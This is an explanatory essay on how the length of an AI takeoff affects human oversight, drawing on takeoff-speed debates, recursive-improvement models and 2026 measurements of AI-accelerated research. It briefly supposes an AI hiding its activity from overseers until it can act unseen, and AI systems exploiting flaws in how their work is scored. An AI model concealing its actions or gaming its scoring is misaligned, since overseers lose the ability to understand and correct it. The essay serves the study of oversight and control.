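# How the length of an AI takeoff affects options for human oversight

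## What the length of a takeoff means and why it might matter for oversight

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's, and its length is the calendar time this takes. Many people who write about AI risk think this length largely determines how much anyone can influence the outcome. If a takeoff lasts years, people can watch the systems change, learn from the early ones and correct mistakes before the later ones arrive, whereas in one that lasts days or weeks they have to rely on what they prepared beforehand.

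A longer takeoff may well help oversight, but only if people use the extra time. Somebody has to examine what the systems are doing, the weaker systems have to be similar enough to the stronger ones that people can learn something about the stronger ones by studying them, and a company or government has to act on what was learned before it is out of date. Extra time can also make oversight harder, for instance by letting more developers catch up.

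### How long is a long takeoff?

The main reason to expect a takeoff is recursive improvement, a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. The generation time is the length of one round of this loop, from one system to the improved system that follows it. The loop has already partly begun, with AI generating half of Google's new code by early 2026.

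The best-known ranges for takeoff length come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also defined the "crossover", the point in a takeoff beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

Other writers use "fast" and "slow" for different stretches of time. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), calls a takeoff slow if it takes months or years.

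In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output rather than elapsed time. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. So Christiano's slow takeoff includes several years in which the economy grows faster than it ever has, before growth speeds up further.

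| | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | minutes to days | months to years | decades to centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days to months | (no such class) | years to decades |
| CeSIA | hours to days | (no such class) | months to years |
| Christiano | a one-year doubling of output with no complete four-year doubling before it | (no such class) | a complete four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling |

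A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. It could be either fast or slow by Christiano's test.

That last result needs explaining, because output does not always track ability. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises this problem, and Christiano's reply contains a small model. Suppose AI can replace human workers one for one and AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1 and ignore its growth at first. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output has also reached 1, and it takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total went from about 1 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. Tripling is roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the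 one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and it takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. The economy grew by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how long the underlying technology took to develop. AI could improve gradually for a decade, stay a small part of the economy for most of that time, and then overtake the rest of the economy within a couple of years. Economists would see a fast takeoff, even though an engineer at an AI company would have had ten years to study the systems. Calendar time is the more useful measure for oversight because tests, staff decisions and laws all take time.

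### Starting date, continuity and the number of developers

The length of a takeoff is separate from the date it starts, though writers often confuse the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, collects several forecasts of the start date, known as "timelines". Prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts cited in the report has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Someone who moves their estimate from 2047 to 2035 still doesn't know whether the passage from there to far greater ability will take a month or ten years. A later start gives people longer to prepare before they can see the systems, whereas a longer takeoff gives them time to prepare while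 they can examine those systems or similar ones.

Continuity, which means progress without sudden jumps, is also separate from length. CeSIA treats it as a measure of surprise. Suppose two takeoffs each multiply some measure of ability by about a thousand. One lasts eight years, with all of the gain coming in three overnight jumps of tenfold each, in the second, fifth and eighth years. The other lasts ten weeks, with ability doubling steadily every week. In the long takeoff, staff have years to examine each system, though what they learn may tell them little about the next. In the short one, each week's system closely resembles the last, but a careful evaluation that takes two months would finish only near the end of the takeoff.

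The term "slow takeoff" obscures this difference. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the confusion to the popularity of Christiano's usage. Christiano expected both a later arrival and a smoother path, and "slow" came to mean "smooth". The post adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. If AI helps with AI research throughout, early gains speed up later ones, whereas a sharp takeoff suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end. The post offers this only as a weak expectation, without data, but it is enough to show that "smooth" and "long" need separate arguments.

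People also confuse the length of a takeoff with the number of developers involved, though a short or a long takeoff could involve one developer or many. Five companies could go through a short takeoff side by side, and a single secret government project could stay ahead through a long one. People tend to picture a short takeoff inside one laboratory and a long one spread across an industry, partly because a developer whose systems improve very quickly can leave its rivals behind before they react, while a longer takeoff gives them time to catch up. One commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* thought the most important difference between the scenarios people argue about was whether development is concentrated in one project or country or spread over many. This matters a good deal for oversight because of a developer's lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest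 rival. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to investigate a problem with less risk of being overtaken than one with a rival a few weeks behind.

### What oversight consists of

Chan and colleagues say that an actor oversees a process to the extent that the actor understands it and uses that understanding to control it. They wrote this definition for AI research and development, but it also applies to a takeoff as a whole. A team that reads every experiment log but cannot halt a training run does not oversee the run. An executive who can halt the run but cannot tell whether there is a reason to does not oversee it either.

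Oversight capacity is the ability to do this work, and it covers expertise, staff time and tools such as monitoring software. An oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. One cause is an organisation leaving its capacity unused, because of cost or negligence. Understanding is the harder part to check from outside. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues and those reported by the AI company Anthropic, such as productivity and the ability to intervene in what AI agents do. It finds that none of them addresses whether staff understand the research their AI systems carry out. A company could report good figures on all of them even if its staff no longer understood how its newest system was developed.

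People can exercise control through human judgement or engineered controls. Human judgement means that people decide case by case and can change course, as when a safety team reads the test results for a new model and recommends against using it for further research. An engineered control is a limit, stop or guarantee that people design in advance and that works without anyone deciding at the time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety-engineering paper, gives an example of an engineered control. It requires an oversight system to be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can carry it out. If the AI becomes too fast for that, the surrounding system must detect this and automatically slow the AI down, or hold back its outputs, until oversight catches up. If the AI has already outrun its overseers and caused losses,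 the paper requires a full halt, an audit of everything the AI did in the meantime, and changes to the design before it may resume.

The example also shows that human judgement and engineered controls depend on each other. Engineers need judgement to choose the limits, and an audit after a halt needs people who can understand what they find. But human judgement takes time whenever it is used, while an engineered control takes most of its time beforehand, in design and testing. This is why takeoff length seems to matter so much for the choice between them.

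Response time is how long oversight takes to get from the first sign of a problem to an effective correction. It can be long compared with a takeoff. For example, a government that reviews AI progress every January could miss a six-month takeoff altogether. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

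### Where the claim comes from

The idea of runaway machine design is older than the worry about how long it would take. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in a paragraph quoted at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument doesn't specify a duration, so the explosion could take thirty years or an afternoon.

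Bostrom treated the length of a takeoff as central. In a slow takeoff, people have time to adapt and respond. In a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The argument for this view was among the most disputed in Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, reconstructs the argument in ten steps, has to supply assumptions for several of them, and judges that the argument does not hold.

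Most of that debate was about how long a takeoff would be, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which length would be better, and gave three reasons for preferring a slow one. First, safety research done far in advance is hard to aim well, because nobody knows what form the eventual systems will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could see the threat more clearly for a while and direct their work at it, which might make the work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change or beyond, and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before. Third, a slow takeoff would be more likely to leave several developers with comparable systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether that is good overall, but thought it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and make the outcome depend less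 on a single system's failure.

The multipliers are guesses, and the second reason assumes that alarm leads to useful research. Even so, the essay concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff when they can influence how AI develops, but that those doing technical safety research today should mostly plan for a fast one. Its reasoning was that little other work would get done in a fast takeoff, so each early contribution would count for more.

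In one of their examples, slowing a takeoff conflicts with understanding the AI. An AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal design, which is a reason against building it. For the same reason, it might be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was much better, they suggested that people should perhaps prefer the opaque design. That would mean giving up some understanding, which is half of oversight, in exchange for time.

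Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about whether the useful period will exist. Christiano argues that somebody will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, and that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The very powerful systems would already have been changing the world, probably for some years, when the incredibly powerful ones arrived, so people would already be alarmed and have some practice.

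Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they will help much. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a precursor an hour earlier that almost did. Chimpanzees have most of what human brains have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small step in ability could produce a large change in behaviour. Yudkowsky also doubts that alarm would lead to sensible action, and points to how slowly governments moved during Covid even when they could see the problem.

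The writer Scott Alexander explained the practical difference in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If Yudkowsky is right, researchers have to finish the necessary theory in advance, without trial and error on the actual system, though whoever builds the first such system would at least fully control the process. If Christiano is right, people can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, and they should put more of their effort into being able to influence companies and policy. But no one would be in charge, and the outcome would depend on ordinary political and economic competition.

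The two positions are also closer than their labels make them sound. In 2018, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. He later raised this to 40–50%, while adding that nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the boundary of the four-year test.

Not everyone who expects a longer takeoff finds it reassuring. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively favours slow takeoffs but does not conclude that they are unambiguously safer. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who goes further and calls Christiano's world "potentially more frightening". Raemon argues that in a smooth takeoff the situation keeps changing while people prepare, so a plan may no longer suit the world by the time they can carry it out.

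## What makes recursive improvement fast or slow

How much time people have to carry out a plan depends on how quickly each AI system leads to a better one. Researchers usually study this with one equation. Let A be some measure of AI ability, and let dA/dt be the amount of ability gained per unit of time. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the basic speed of improvement. The exponent r sets how strongly current ability speeds up further gains, and much of the disagreement about takeoff length is about the value of r.

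Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before it. When r is 1, the doubling time is constant, so A grows exponentially. Successive doublings take longer when r is below 1 and less time when r is above 1.

| r | Kind of growth | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | twice as long as the last |
| 1/2 | quadratic | about 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | exponential | the same as the last |
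| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long as the last |

With r above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the curve becomes vertical on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before that date. But if the ceiling on ability is very high, the equation could fit for most of the rise in ability, and most of that rise would then happen near the very end.

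### What pushes r up or down

Several recent models of recursive improvement start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, since doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays constant, r is 1 − β, and progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1 − β is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

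AI could change this by supplying the labour itself. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person can, and let A be the efficiency of its software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, r is 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. This happens when the extra researchers from each improvement outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. For example, with invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

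Limited computing power can reverse that result, because AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Suppose experiments matter as much as labour, and the computing power for them stays fixed. Doubling the labour then raises total research effort by only about 41%, which in effect halves λ to 0.3. This lowers r to 0.8, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If extra labour were useless without extra experiments, r would drop to 0.5.

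In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider both this problem and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They think both problems have possible workarounds, and that the feedback could be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe more ways the loop could weaken. AI may be unable to do some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and human labour would then be the scarce input. Good data could also run short, as could the computing power for running AI researchers or for training the systems they design.

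The choice of what A measures also matters. Software efficiency is much easier to define than intelligence, but an explosion in efficiency is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so even unlimited efficiency might leave a system worse than people at tasks a computer can't check.

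### Improvement comes in rounds

Ord's main point is that AI improvements feed back into research in steps, not continuously as the equation assumes. Developers have to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next one. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the noise gets louder at about that interval. People rarely notice steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

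Ord counts rounds of improvement. After any finite number of rounds n, ability Aₙ is still finite, however large the gain ΔAₙ from one round to the next. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds within a finite time, which requires the generation time Tₙ of each round to shrink towards zero.

It also has to shrink fast enough. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, though slowly. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds one year. Ord's theorem combines this with a condition on the gains. Ability grows without limit in finite time if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity:

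A(t) has a singularity ⇔ ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can finish infinitely many stretches of a course. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If rounds shorten in proportion to 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies ability by 2^A, which soon becomes an astronomical factor. If rounds shorten very slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even when round n adds only 1/n to ability.

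In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but in Ord's version growth can easily be faster than exponential without ever reaching one. This is the default if gains keep increasing but rounds can't become arbitrarily short.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates how recursive improvement can accelerate. Suppose AI does the work of designing faster computers, and computer speed takes two years to double. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, at which point computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

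Suppose that no round can take less than three months. Making chips or training a system might take that long, or people might insist on reviewing each system before using it to build the next. The first four doublings go as before. After that, growth is exponential again, with speed doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. Doublings are then eight times as frequent as at the start.

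| Doublings | Total gain | Time with no floor | Time with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 3 years 10½ months | 4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 1½ days short of 4 years | 5 years 3 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 7 years 9 months |

If there were a minimum round length, an evaluation that takes two months would fit into every round. Without one, it would stop fitting at the fifth doubling, which lasts six weeks. Growth with the minimum is exponential because each round doubles speed. If each round instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth would become linear, and if each round multiplied speed by more than the last, growth would remain faster than exponential.

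Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short the cycle of AI self-improvement can get. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, takes months. Rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds, but this software is such a small part of the system that the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

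On this view, an explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at their pace. AI then takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling, which could be well below the limits of intelligence, for instance at the limit of what neural networks can do with the available chips.

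Ord notes that ruling out a singularity doesn't make recursive improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. A company that used to have two years between major systems would have about ten weeks.

### The pace in 2026

The most detailed measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They drew on about fifteen interviews with employees and on internal data about benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates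 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. It estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

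METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said the figure might be lower in that comparison because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

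*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise kept the same pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found that the full data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters a lot for takeoff length because a jump from building a larger model might not happen again, whereas a steeper trend widens the gap every month.

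METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen early signs of this.

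Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help its competitors move faster. The redacted material covered estimates of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts, which someone would need to estimate r. The public can examine the benchmark trend but has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, and for its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for risks from automated research.

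The parts of research that AI cannot yet do could slow recursive improvement. If AI made half the work on a project instant and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take half as long as before. But later systems may be able to do more of the remaining work.

### How long forecasters expect a takeoff to last

Forecasts of takeoff length are hard to compare directly because they start and stop at different points. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought modelled what happens once AI can do all AI research, assuming no extra chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right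 now* (2026), Cotra extrapolated from METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

| Forecast | Result | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | about 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress within a year, and about 20% of more than 10 years' | returns to software research and the distance to its limits |
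| AI Futures Project (Eli Lifland's estimates) | 30% chance of a takeoff under 1 year, 60% of one under 3 years | AI's skill at choosing research improves faster than ideas get harder |
| Cotra | superintelligence within a year of November 2026, on a naive extrapolation | acceleration compounds |
| Cunningham and colleagues | no self-sustaining acceleration yet, though it could begin soon | AI's effect on research productivity per unit of ability |

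Davidson and Houlden's model uses an equation of the kind Jones developed. Its results depend on how much AI speeds up research at the start, the value of r, how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, and how far software is from its limits. The percentages come from Forethought's summary of the paper, which measures progress in years at the recent combined rate for chips and software. Ten years of such progress in one year would be roughly the tenfold speed-up that worried Ord. In a forum post about the paper, Davidson and Houlden call the model "extremely basic" and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

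The AI Futures Model puts more weight on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and learning from experiments. In the model, once AI can write all the code, faster coding matters less and less because researchers are waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The speed of improvement then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out. If it does, each doubling of ability can take less time than the last, even without more chips. In the project's simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes progress stalled until more computing power was available.

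The numbers in the table also depend a good deal on judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 43% chance of one under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, manufacturing and the rest of the economy, and because AI companies with abundant labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

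Cotra infers that if overall progress at Anthropic has doubled and growth in training compute has not changed, software progress must have more than doubled. If software used to provide half of all progress, it has to become three times as fast to double the total, and if it provided two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments are equally important, so effective labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress. Making software progress two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra settles on an increase of about ten times, while Anthropic's staff report about twelve.

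Cotra uses the comparison of a researcher who does ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. If that multiplier keeps rising as AI improves, superintelligence could arrive within a year.

 

The same arithmetic can also support the sceptics, since ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress. Under the same assumptions, with software providing half of progress, reaching four times the old pace would require software progress to become seven times as fast. That takes 49 times the original labour, compared with nine times for the first doubling. The second doubling therefore requires more than a fivefold increase in labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI labour might well grow that much, since developers can run more copies of better systems, but the extrapolation requires it to do so repeatedly.

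Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the gain at roughly 9% per point for the period since coding agents appeared. When they published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, they already thought the effect was getting stronger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's results that recent points must have added more to research productivity than earlier ones.

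Some economists expect faster labour to make little difference unless computing power also grows faster. Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this view, because progress roughly doubled while growth in computing power did not speed up. The findings don't rule out a later shortage of computing power for experiments, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips would never discover them. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and doubts that people could handle that pace.

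### Why a year or two of data cannot settle the question

Forecasts of the takeoff have changed quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, places the whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They now expect an AI researcher better than any human researcher to arrive in 2027.

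Better data would help, but even an exact measurement of the current pace of progress is not enough to predict the future pace. Suppose progress in 2026 ran at twice its old pace. If it stays at that pace, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles every year, they will bring 28 years' worth (4 + 8 + 16).

Ord shows that this difficulty is general. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the entire relationship between ability and further improvement, and a weak stretch can be followed by a much stronger one. An estimate of r above 1 over some range is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. Even a rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), which never becomes vertical.

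Small errors in r also have large consequences. If the first doubling takes a year and the standard equation holds, an r of 1.1 leads to a singularity after about 15 years, and an r of 1.5 after less than three and a half. Each doubling takes 3.5% longer than the last if r is 0.95 and 3.4% less time if r is 1.05, and these differences compound over a takeoff. By comparison, METR's estimate of the recent speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data.

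How fast AI seems to improve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR's "time horizon" tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a person, and an infinite value would mean only that AI does that kind of task with perfect reliability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in the AI Futures Model, a single assumption about how the time-horizon trend curves could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

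Direct experiments have also had measurement problems. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and began a larger trial that August to see if this had changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new results were unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people AI helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

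Generation time is easier to observe than r, since a company knows when it starts training a system and when its staff begin using that system to build the next. Overseers also need to know generation time because it determines how long they have to study a system before it is out of date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report generation time, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

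## How much human attention each decision gets

A company may have two months to study an AI system before the next one replaces it, and still barely look at it. How closely people examine a system also depends on how many of them are available and how much else they have to examine. A simple formula combines these:

attention per decision = H × L / N

H is the number of hours a month that reviewers can spend on oversight, L is the length of the takeoff in months, and N is the number of decisions during the takeoff that need human judgement. Such decisions might include whether to trust an experiment, accept a change to the code that trains the next system, or let a new system start work on its successor.

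Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each work 120 hours a month, for a total of 2,400 hours a month. If the takeoff lasts 12 months and involves 14,400 decisions, each decision gets two hours of review on average. If it lasts 24 months with the same number of decisions, each gets four hours. But if the number of decisions also doubles, the average stays at two hours.

Whether a longer takeoff allows more attention per decision depends on what makes it longer. If chips are scarce, AI systems run fewer experiments each month, and people have more months to consider roughly the same number of results. The same is true if a company deliberately waits between steps. But if good ideas are hard to find, the AI systems may need ten times as many experiments to make the same progress, so the number of decisions rises along with the length of the takeoff. Attention per decision could fall in a longer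 takeoff if AI labour gets cheaper over time and the company keeps using more of it.

The formula gives only an average. A sensible company would spend weeks on the decision to train a new system and no time on renaming a file. It can also reduce N by deciding that people no longer need to review some class of decisions. This raises the average time available for each remaining decision, which improves oversight if a machine can check the delegated decisions reliably but worsens it if not.

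### How automation changes the oversight gap

Both H and N change as AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues list ways this could narrow or widen the gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

The shortage of human attention for each decision could shrink because AI systems that write code and run experiments free researchers to spend more time on oversight. These systems also leave far more records than a person does, including logs, written reasoning and data on the model's internal activity, which reviewers can use to reconstruct how a result came about. Companies can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. Automated research could also produce better monitoring tools, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes, leaving less to correct.

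Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per week than people do. Their results may be harder to follow, for instance if they rely on new mathematics. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could review this work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors because they no longer work on the code themselves. Faster progress also puts them under time pressure. AI systems may make more mistakes than people because they lack ability, because someone has tampered with their training data, or because they exploit flaws in how their work is scored. If each new model is a larger advance than new models are today, the decision to build one has higher stakes and deserves more thought.

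Chan and colleagues are also concerned that if AI development needs very few people, a handful of them could end up deciding whether to build dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them inside or outside the company. More hours of review by the same people would not solve that.

The list does not include the size of any of these effects, but some are more automatic than others. The volume of work rises as soon as a company runs more agents. Detailed logs, however, are of little use unless someone reads them, and freed time helps only if managers assign it to oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may instead spend that time making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

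### A worked example with ten generations

Human review takes up a larger share of the total time if machine work speeds up and people don't. Suppose a company goes through ten generations of AI systems. Machine work on the first takes 16 weeks, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, so machine work adds up to about 32 weeks. If people spend four weeks reviewing each system before it may build the next, review adds 40 weeks, for a total of about 72.

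| Generation | Machine work | Machine work plus four weeks of review | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 weeks | 20 weeks | 20% |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 50% |
| 5 | 1 week | 5 weeks | 80% |
| 7 | under 2 days | 4¼ weeks | 94% |
| 10 | about 5 hours | just over 4 weeks | 99% |

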